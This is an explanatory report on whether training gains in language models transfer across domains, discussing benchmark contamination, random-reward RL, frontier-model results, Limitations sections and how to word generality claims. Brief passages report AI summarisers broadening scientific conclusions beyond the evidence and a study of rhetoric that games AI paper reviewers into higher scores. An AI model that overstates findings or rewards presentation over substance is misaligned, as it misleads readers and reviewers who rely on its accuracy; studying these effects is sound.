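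Hu and colleagues used MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 for three of their four maths benchmarks, and at least 11 of their 18 models derive from Qwen, so some of their in-domain gains may come from recalling leaked questions. Recall is less likely to explain the gains in Huan and colleagues' RL run, because its score also rose from 9.3% to 38.0% on AIME 2025. Its base model, Qwen3, came out a few months after that competition, so leakage is unlikely but possible.

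A drop in scores on newer questions is weaker evidence of leakage than a model's ability to complete the text of old ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models score highly on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 but that their scores drop sharply on AIME 2025, and interprets this as a sign of contamination. But AIME is a harder competition, so scores would likely be lower even without leakage.

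New questions therefore need to match the old ones in difficulty. In 2024 Scale AI did this with GSM1k, about a thousand school maths problems written to resemble an older set, GSM8K. Some families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well on both.

Another approach is to remove details that could help a model recall the outcome. Wang and colleagues' company reports date from 2001 to 2024, so a model's training data could include what happened to the shares. Wang and colleagues replaced company names, stock symbols and dates with placeholders and tested Qwen3-32B again. The correlation between its output and first-day returns fell only from 0.076 to 0.072, but the correlation with next-day returns fell from 0.039 to 0.028. Most of the first-day result therefore doesn't depend on recognising a name, although the remaining text and figures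 could still identify some companies.

### Random rewards

The strangest evidence comes from RL with rewards unrelated to the answer. If a coin toss decides the reward, GRPO is equally likely to favour right and wrong answers, so one might expect no improvement.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. A 20-point gain in this model's MATH-500 score therefore does not show that a new training method taught it any maths.

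Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result and proposed contamination as the explanation. They also found that the official chat template lowered the untuned Qwen's score, so much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the performance the model already had without the template.

To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with long strings of operations. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's general strength in maths, explains the earlier gains.

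The experiment doesn't fully separate those explanations, because it changed the task as well as removing the leaked questions. Competition problems require a plan, while the new problems require long and accurate calculation. Random rewards might bring out a habit that helps with competition problems but not with long calculations. New competition problems as hard as those in MATH-500 would be a better test.

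*Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations for the gains. Shao and colleagues attributed them to clipping, a limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. They argued that clipping strengthens what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of program code. A later study found this effect too small to explain the gains, reported improvements in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, and the review treats the question as open.

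*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also responds to the concern about contamination by noting that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly addresses the concern, because a model trained on uncontaminated problems can still recall test questions from pretraining.

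The latest experiments suggest that at least some of the effect does not require contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no question to solve or remember, and assigned rewards at random. The results for OLMo-2 differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper argues that the instruction draws out behaviour the model is already capable of, and that some random updates happen to reinforce it.

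If so, RL on maths could also raise scores in another domain by making existing abilities easier to use, even if the maths content contributed nothing. Training a second copy of the model with random rewards and testing it on that domain would show how much of the gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

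## Frontier models and results in actual use

Most of the experiments so far added one kind of training to a fairly small model. Companies train frontier models, the most capable ones available, on many kinds of work at once, and this breadth may make gains spread. A model trained on thousands of different tasks could pick up habits that help with almost anything, such as testing an idea on a simple case first.

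Recent results on frontier models support this argument, but outsiders can't use them to calculate a transfer gain because they don't have a copy of the model without the training in question. They can only see how well the finished model handles work that looks unfamiliar.

### Fifty calculations with unpublished answers

In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the models of early 2025 did not solve most of the research-level problems. Twenty months later, in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for problems from current research with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up.

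Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it until the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem was based on a paper about black strings in five-dimensional spacetime and required calculating a similar quantity in four dimensions. A solver has to know or find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

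The team tested five agents, meaning models with software tools, and ran each problem with and without web search. These are the numbers solved out of 50:

| Model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Most of the methods were familiar to the models, although the answers were new. Many problems depend on published formulas, yet web search made little difference, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. They still had to adapt what they knew, and the weaker models sometimes failed to do so. On the black-string problem, for example, Gemini and GLM found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

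Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that solutions leaked. But a leak is unlikely to explain Astra's score. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions, and a model reproducing leaked solutions would have repeated those mistakes. Luck is a larger worry because each agent had only one run. Astra got 49 of 50 problems right, so its true success rate on problems like these could be as low as about 90%.

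The one problem that no agent solved also had an unusual form. Agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution involved some play on the question's wording.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 63 problems that require models to give published results and 43 that require them to work out what follows when the theoretical conditions are changed. Across five models, accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the altered problems without reference material. The wider range on the altered problems suggests that models differ more in handling changed conditions than in reproducing known results, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

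### Proteins that bind to a target

Designing proteins is a bigger departure for a language model, and specialised models trained on biological data usually do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models doing it with reasoning and code. The main laboratory test concerned binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule that a drug is meant to block. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, outlines the procedure:

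1. GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes to fit five target proteins.
2. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make.
3. A partner company made 322 of them and found that 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets.

Every target had at least one binder, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 binders and another for only one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. That rate is far higher, but the models were modifying existing molecules instead of starting from scratch.

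RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. This is only loosely comparable with the 10.9%, because the targets and selection steps differed. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of building a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7%, RFdiffusion scored 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

The 10.9% figure is for the whole pipeline, including the specialised models. Researchers could isolate GPT-6.2's contribution by giving those models shapes from another source and comparing the success rates.

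It is also unclear how unfamiliar the task was to GPT-6. The designs were new, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the model trained on protein structures or practised similar design tasks. oaoage notes OpenAI's caution that memorisation may have affected some of the computer-scored benchmarks.

### Probing for undisclosed training data

Outsiders can sometimes find out part of what a model trained on. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 proteins and asked for the next amino acids. Hardly anyone has written about these proteins, so a model could not have learned much about them from ordinary text. Tu repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled, to measure how much the models gained from knowing real sequences.

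Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35% and 7.5%. All five GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had a difference of less than 3 points between real and shuffled proteins.

The recent Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as one would expect if they had learned from sequence databases. They could also predict proteins that first became public in August 2026, after their training ended, so they had learned general patterns as well as particular entries.

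Tu's results suggest that proteins were a source domain for Claude, whose good performance on them an outsider might otherwise have credited to general reasoning. The results also make transfer a more plausible explanation for GPT-6's designs, but they don't establish it, because the test detects only knowledge of raw sequences. GPT-6 could have trained on structures or on worked examples of protein design without the test revealing it.

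### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

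These tasks were new and much longer than earlier ones, but most involve software, which developers train on heavily. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely the training tasks resembled these. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

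METR also included work that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models are getting better at this kind of work too, but from a lower level.

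### Medical advice for members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that pass medical exams also help people decide if they should see a doctor. The randomised study had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a patient's symptoms and circumstances. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

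The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts show that users left out important symptoms and that models sometimes misinterpreted the users' descriptions. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but it often mentioned wrong ones too, and users had to work out which to believe.

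The team also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real participants, so a developer who tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how much the model helps.

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. A newer model might ask better questions or give clearer advice, and repeating the study with one would show whether that is enough. But the 2024 models didn't fail mainly because they lacked medical knowledge, so higher exam scores alone are weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

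### Code that passes its tests

Similarly, code can pass every automatic test and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the projects' tests, but METR judged none of them ready to merge without further work. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

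METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a larger sample. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers are inconsistent and can be strict with people too. On review, they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The estimate of one half allows for this. But the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't produce acceptable code.

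Newer models do better by this standard but are still far from perfect. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the following month and reported that it scored 49.1%, the highest among the models it compared. This score can't be compared with METR's results to measure progress because FrontierCode and SWE-bench use different tasks.

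### Research work inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An average of these figures would be of little use to a manager deciding which tasks to give the agents.

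Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google. For an 80% chance of success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios probably overstate the problem. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of general capability, so errors in that conversion affect the result. The companies' tasks may also have been harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, for instance because they depended on knowledge the agent didn't have. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an office can safely delegate.

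Benchmark progress sometimes carries over to actual use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, but because it assigned people to models at random, it is better evidence of the newer model's effect than most before-and-after comparisons of upgrades.

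### New subjects and new standards

The physics problems covered different subject matter in a familiar form. Each agent received a complete written question, worked alone and had to produce one correct answer. In the medical study, the subject was familiar to the models, but they received the information in pieces from people who didn't know which symptoms mattered, and success depended on what those people did afterwards. The maintainers kept the programming task but judged the code by whether it was worth adding to the project instead of whether it passed tests.

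Under the broad definition in the first section, all of these are distribution shifts. Training on checkable problems seems to prepare a model much better for new subjects than for new users or standards. This makes sense because such training rewards correct answers to complete questions but does not directly reward asking about a symptom the user has not mentioned or writing code that other people can maintain.

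The pilot with the training script fits this explanation. It involved people, but the goal was a shorter running time, which they could measure at any moment. Protein design fits less neatly, because the final test was whether a molecule bound in a laboratory, and passing a computer's checks did not guarantee that.

The contrast may partly reflect general progress in the models, since the physics results come from models released in 2026, while the medical study and METR's code reviews used models from 2024 and 2025. Progress can't fully explain it, because METR's tests of judgement and OpenAI's internal results are recent but still uneven.

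This suggests two tests for the company with the legal summariser. The first is to try a strong general model, which might summarise discharge letters well if the prompt explains what a doctor needs. To find out whether the summaries help on a ward, the company would have to give them to doctors and check the decisions they make.

### Do findings on small models apply to large ones?

Most of the controlled experiments described earlier used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and there is good reason to doubt that their results hold for frontier models. Ren and colleagues found that the same maths training improved a 14-billion-parameter model in programming and science but made a 1.7-billion-parameter model worse. If larger models keep getting better at learning general habits from examples, experiments on small models will underestimate transfer in frontier models.

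Many of the small models' apparent losses also came from answers that a marking program couldn't read. A frontier model that reliably follows formatting instructions should have fewer such losses and fewer of the matching false gains, so its results would be easier to interpret but not necessarily better.

Tan and colleagues, however, found almost no transfer from maths to programming or science in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is probably small by frontier standards, but transfer didn't noticeably increase with size in their study. The theoretical limits on what source-domain scores can guarantee don't depend on model size either.

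A model can also do well across domains without any transfer, if the developer has added proteins, contracts and discharge letters to the training data. Those results may not predict how the model will do on work that the developer didn't think of.

The small-model experiments and the frontier results can also both be right, because the experiments measure the effect of adding narrow training to an existing model, while the frontier results describe models produced by very broad training. A frontier model could be excellent at discharge letters and still get worse at them after a company tunes it on contract judgments, and its higher starting score leaves more room for a decline.

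A developer could test the case for breadth directly by leaving one field, such as protein science, out of a large training run and then testing the model on that field. Removing a field completely from pretraining text would be difficult, but removing it from the later stages of training would be feasible. Comparing this model with one trained on all fields would show how much skill in the omitted field comes from training on the others.

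## What authors say about the limits of their results

Until developers run tests like that one, readers who want to know how far a published gain extends must rely largely on what the researchers write about it. The field's main conferences now require researchers to say something about the limits of their results.

### What the conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required a checklist with each paper since 2021 (NeurIPS, 2021). In the 2026 template, NeurIPS asks whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope, and says that claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify their answer in a sentence or two. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist but only encourages a separate section on limitations.

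This is the right question, but authors answer it about their own work, and NeurIPS warns them that reviewers will view a "no" unfavourably. Nearly all of them therefore have a reason to answer "yes".

The Association for Computational Linguistics runs leading conferences on language technology, including ACL and EMNLP. EMNLP made a "Limitations" section compulsory in 2022, and ACL did the same for 2023. ACL's call for papers, *Main Conference* (2022), listed the requirement among the major changes. ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that now handles submissions, rejects papers without the section.

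The limitations section doesn't count towards the page limit, and it can't contain new methods, analysis or results. If the company in this report's first section wrote a paper about its summariser, it could admit there that it had tested the summariser only on contract judgments. If it had also tested discharge letters, it would have to report those scores in the main text, where they would count towards the page limit.

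In its instructions to reviewers, ACL Rolling Review lists common faults in papers, including claims about a population that the sample doesn't represent. It gives the examples of presenting results on a few question-answering benchmarks as results about "reasoning", and results on models of a certain size as results about language models in general. It also tells reviewers not to demand an extra experiment unless the paper's claim depends on it. Under these rules, a reviewer could insist on a test with discharge letters if the company claimed "a better summariser", but not if it claimed "a better summariser of contract judgments".

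Authors might fear that admitting a limit will get their paper rejected. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges this fear in its checklist and promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations.

### Sixteen thousand Limitations sections

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied what authors write in these sections. They collected 16,067 of them from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025, far too many to read by hand, so they used language models and checked the work:

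1. One model split each section into short passages.
2. A second model labelled each passage with one or more categories from a list, such as "scope limitation" or "future work", and could propose a new category if none fitted.
3. The model grouped similar proposals and recommended whether to add, merge or reject them.
4. The researchers made the final decision on each recommendation, then ran the next batch of papers with the updated list.

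On 150 sections that people had also labelled, the model's F1 score was 0.80. The people agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.644 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Adding the model as an extra annotator barely changed the score, to 0.647, so the model was about as consistent as another person would have been.

Its agreement with the final human labels was higher than that for limits of scope, at 0.717, but only 0.494 for "methodological constraints", the other very common category. The check used the original list of 25 categories and didn't cover the 25 that the researchers added later.

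Before the rule requiring a Limitations section, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share jumped to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and reached 100% by EMNLP 2025. Among papers with one, the share that reported a limit of scope rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025.

The 30% starting point for that rise is uncertain. Judging by the published counts, only about 77 papers from 2020 had a Limitations section, so the margin of error is around 10 percentage points. Those authors had also volunteered to discuss their limits, so they may not have been typical. Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that the rule may not have caused the increase, because large language models spread through the field at the same time.

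A comparison between 2022 and 2025 is safer. More than nine in ten of the 2022 sections came from EMNLP, where the rule already applied. These are the shares of sections that reported each kind of scope limit, according to a further round of labelling by a model:

| Kind of limit | Typical admission | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Tested only small models, or one family | 11.0% | 17.5% |
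| Tasks | Tested only short or simple tasks | 13.2% | 14.6% |
| Languages | Tested only English, or a few languages | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| Datasets | Used one dataset, or a narrow selection | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Evaluation method | Tested prompting but not fine-tuning | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Domain | Studied only one specialised field | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Modality | Used only text | 1.4% | 4.8% |

Admissions about model scale grew the most, which is consistent with large language models driving part of the change. Many university teams can't afford to run the biggest models and often say so.

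Only 8.1% of the 2025 sections named the domain as a limit. That seems low, given how many of the experiments described earlier used a single training domain, but nobody has counted how many of these papers tested only one domain, so we can't tell from this figure how many authors left the limit out.

Authors also seldom mention contamination or sensitivity to the prompt, which distorted many of the results in earlier sections. In ACL papers from 2021 to 2025, each problem came up in only about 2% of Limitations sections. Some of the other papers had no reason to raise either problem, particularly those from before prompting became common. The accuracy check is little help with these figures, because contamination came up in only one of the 150 sections and sensitivity to the prompt wasn't yet on the list.

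### Three limits in 140 words

The median limitations section in 2025 was 139 words long at both conferences. The average number of different limitations per section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025, while sections stayed roughly the same length or got shorter. That leaves fewer than 50 words for each limitation. In that space an author can write "we tested only contract judgments", but can hardly explain which features of a contract judgment the method relies on, which a hospital would need to know.

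Limitations sections also resemble each other across research areas. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 areas on 40 kinds of limitation and found significant differences from the average in only 32 of the 1,160 combinations. In one of these, summarisation papers listed reliance on automatic scores as a limitation 3.3 times as often as expected. The similarity might mean authors copy standard phrases, although a test with so many comparisons would miss modest differences between areas.

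Of the papers written entirely by employees of large companies, 56.6% reported limits of scope, compared with 63.6% of papers with no large-company authors. This was the only significant difference between the two groups. Company researchers may be less candid, or they may have fewer limits to report, because they can usually afford to test larger models and model scale is the most common limit of scope.

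### Soft landings and buffers

In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had Limitations sections in which the model detected no limitation. The researchers read these sections and found that some mentioned a limit only as future work. For example, a paper on the legal summariser might say that "extending the method to medical text is a promising direction" without saying that nobody had tried it. A hurried reader could take that as a plan to improve a method that already works.

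More often, authors state the limit and then soften it, which Thaeprasit and colleagues call a "soft landing". When a limitation was followed directly by a different kind of statement, that statement was about future work in 40.2% of cases, compared with 32.8% when they shuffled the order of the statements within each paper. It was a justification, such as a lack of computing power, in 19.7% of cases, compared with 17.0% after shuffling.

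In a "preemptive buffer", authors report a strong result directly before a limitation. An invented example is "Our summariser beats every earlier system on contract judgments, but it does worse than the base model on news." Of the other statements that came directly before a limitation, 17.5% reported strong results, compared with 11.8% after shuffling. The pattern was clearest where authors admitted that their method had performed poorly. A strong result came directly before 23.3% of those admissions, compared with 9.1% after shuffling.

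These patterns are real but fairly mild, and the researchers point out that the order of statements can't show what authors intended. It is natural to follow a gap in the evidence with a plan to fill it. The buffer in the invented example is also harmless, because the sentence reports both results. Some authors also follow a limitation with what they did about it, most often after admissions of contamination, 24.1% of which were followed by such a step.

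### What the abstract still claims

Thaeprasit and colleagues read only the Limitations sections, and they say their findings capture what authors report rather than what is true. The data don't include limits that authors didn't notice or chose not to mention.

The study also doesn't show whether authors narrowed their main claims to match the limits they reported. Authors can claim a general improvement in the abstract and admit on the last page that every test used one kind of text. Both conferences' rules forbid this in principle, but Thaeprasit and colleagues would count such a paper the same as one whose authors named the domain in the abstract. The increase from 30% to 65% may therefore mean that authors have become more careful in their claims, or only that they have moved the admissions into a compulsory section.

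Someone could take a sample of papers and compare the domains tested, the scope claimed in the abstract, and the limits admitted at the end. Much of the material for this is already available because Thaeprasit and colleagues have published their collection of Limitations sections.

### AI reviewers prefer broader claims

Language models now help to review papers as well as write them. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers score a paper differently when only its presentation changes. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, with 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper in several ways while trying to keep the methods, results and scientific meaning the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites.

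One pair of rewrites changed the scope of the claims. The broader version stretched them as far as the rewriting model thought the evidence allowed, and the narrower version tied them to the settings that the researchers had tested. Other pairs made claims of novelty bolder or more cautious, or gave favourable comparisons more or less emphasis. These are the average changes in the overall score, where 6 means an acceptable paper and the highest scores are between 8 and 10:

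| What changed | Bolder version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |

Narrowing a paper's claims lowered its score about twice as much as broadening them raised it. The broader version was 9 percentage points more likely than the narrower one to score 6 or higher, and it did better for more than 100 of the 120 papers.

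Li and colleagues also told the reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it affected the science. These stricter instructions lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but the penalty for narrower claims remained, at 0.27 points with the standard instructions and 0.31 with the strict ones.

The penalty depended on the reviewer. GPT-5.5 changed its average score for the narrower versions by less than 0.1 points, regardless of which model had rewritten the papers or what instructions it received. The other reviewers must therefore account for nearly all of the average penalty, and a conference could avoid much of it by choosing its reviewing model carefully.

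Narrower framing mainly lowered reviewers' ratings of a paper's contribution, and a paper that claims less might reasonably seem to contribute less. But the experiments were supposed to be the same in both versions, so reviewers who judged the contribution by what the evidence supported should have scored them about equally. A more serious concern is that the rewriting may have changed the content. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the discussion of results, while the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and code, so some narrower versions may have left out something useful.

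The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people react the same way. Its practical importance also depends on how much conferences rely on AI reviews. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which reviewers could use a model supplied by the conference for some papers and no model for others. NeurIPS warns those reviewers that authors may have adjusted their text to get a better review from a model, which it calls a grey zone rather than a clear violation. A researcher who asks a model to criticise a draft and keeps revising until the score rises could also unintentionally end up making broader claims than they started with.

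These results suggest that authors have an unfortunate incentive to make broad claims in the title, abstract and introduction and admit the limits in a separate Limitations section. That section doesn't count towards the page limit, and conferences tell reviewers not to penalise authors for it, whereas narrowing the earlier claims may lower the score if a model reviews the paper. Li and colleagues didn't test this combination, but they could easily do so by adding a Limitations section to the broader version and seeing whether the score changed.

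### Qualifications that disappear in summaries

Limitations stated on a paper's last page help only those who read that far, and many people now read a machine-written summary instead. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the texts did, for example by turning a finding about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general.

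Most of the models broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people. The texts were scientific and medical rather than papers about language models, but a qualifier like "on contract judgments" seems as easy to drop as "in adults over 65".

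All ten models in the study are now well behind current ones, but the problem may not have gone away, because the newer of the ten tended to do worse than the older ones.

The limits of a result can also get lost when later papers cite it. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers about citations that misstate what a paper found, and calls this particularly worrying as more authors rely on machine-written summaries instead of reading the work. Later papers could then report a gain measured on one domain as a general improvement, which is one reason to state the domain in the same sentence as the result.

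## How to test and word a claim of general capability

Naming the domain beside the result helps, but someone who wants to use the method elsewhere needs more detail. A complete claim gives the method, the base models, the source data, the target domains and how they differ from the source, the size of each change with its uncertainty, and what remains untested. When a paper omits one of these details, readers tend to assume the broadest scope. If it doesn't name the base model, for example, they will assume that the gain applies to theirs.

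Suppose the company tunes a new version of its legal summariser. It trains one base model three times on contract judgments, tests each trained model on 1,000 documents of each kind, and averages the scores, which are again invented and out of 100. The change in score has a standard deviation of 30 points across documents, so the average change for each kind has a margin of error of about 2 points.

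| Test material | Change after tuning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New contract judgments (source) | +12 | 10 to 14 |
| News articles | +2 | 0 to 4 |
| Medical notes | −4 | −6 to −2 |
| Product manuals | +5 | 3 to 7 |

The company can say with some confidence that tuning helped with judgments and manuals and made medical notes worse. It can say much less about kinds of document it didn't test.

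### Constraints on generality

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they often test students at one university and then write about people in general. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, published in 2017, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every research paper state which wider populations its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. Besides describing where their participants came from, researchers would say whether they expect the same result from students elsewhere, from all adults, or only from people like those they tested.

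The statement covers participants, materials, procedures and historical setting. The nearest equivalents for a language-model paper are the base models, the texts, the prompts and scoring, and the date.

One of their sample statements is about bridge players, who remembered their past results accurately but overestimated how well they would do in each session. It predicts the same pattern in other games of skill against regular opponents, because overconfidence had already been found in many tasks. It includes the caveat that the pattern might hold only for games that mix skill with luck, as bridge does.

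Nobody can list every factor that might matter, so Simons and colleagues ask authors to state known limits and anything experts would consider important, then add a standard sentence saying they have no reason to think anything else matters. They accept either direct evidence or theory as grounds for expecting a result to generalise, but treat a purely theoretical expectation as "not yet supported".

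The company's statement might read: "We expect similar gains on contract judgments from other English-speaking countries, which are structured in much the same way. We do not expect these gains on documents for non-lawyers, because our example summaries put the ruling first. The results may depend on the base model, and we tested only one."

This is more useful than an ordinary limitation because it includes predictions that could turn out wrong. If someone finds no gain on Australian contract judgments, the company was wrong. The gain on manuals already counts against the second prediction, so the company should revise it. Even a well-explained expectation about an untested domain is still only a guess.

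### Four strengths of claim

The stronger the claim, the more testing it needs. The table gives the least that would support each one.

| Claim | Wording for the summariser | Least design that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| On this dataset | "Scores 12 points higher on this set of contract judgments" | Scores before and after, on items that played no part in tuning or in choosing the model |
| In this domain | "Improves summaries of English-language contract judgments" | The same comparison on judgments from several courts, with no case or topic shared with the training data, and repeated training runs |
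| Across these domains | "Improves summaries of contract judgments and manuals, but worsens medical notes" | Scores before and after in every domain that the team tested, with an interval for each, and domains chosen before training |
| In general | "Improves summaries of business documents" | A defined population of domains, a random sample large enough to make a loss in the next domain unlikely, and base models from several families |

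NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider uncertainty interval because the test questions are only a sample of that population. When NIST analysed 22 models, it found that two models could differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The similar questions still come from the same domain, so neither measure covers transfer to other domains.

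A claim about named domains doesn't require a random sample of domains, because it doesn't extend to any others. Many teams can't support a stronger claim.

Nobody can test a claim of general capability until "general" is defined. Nobody has a list of every kind of text, but the company could list the forty kinds of document that its customers handle and draw ten at random to test. The claim "improves summaries of our customers' documents" would then have a definite meaning.

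NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidelines in January 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the guidelines advise evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers.

### What each part of the design is for

Choosing target domains before training prevents a team from reporting only the favourable ones. Suppose a method has no effect on average, and its measured changes vary between domains about as much as in the example. A team that tested ten domains and reported only the best three would, on average, show a gain of about 5 points. If the team posted a dated public list of the domains before training, readers could check that the team had reported them all.

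To measure any gain from tuning, the team needs to test the system before and after on the same items, with the same scoring and a prompt that suits each version.

Repeated training runs help rule out chance as the explanation for a gain, but a claim about the method itself also requires testing several base models. A team that can do six training runs would usually learn more from two runs on each of three base models than from six runs on one.

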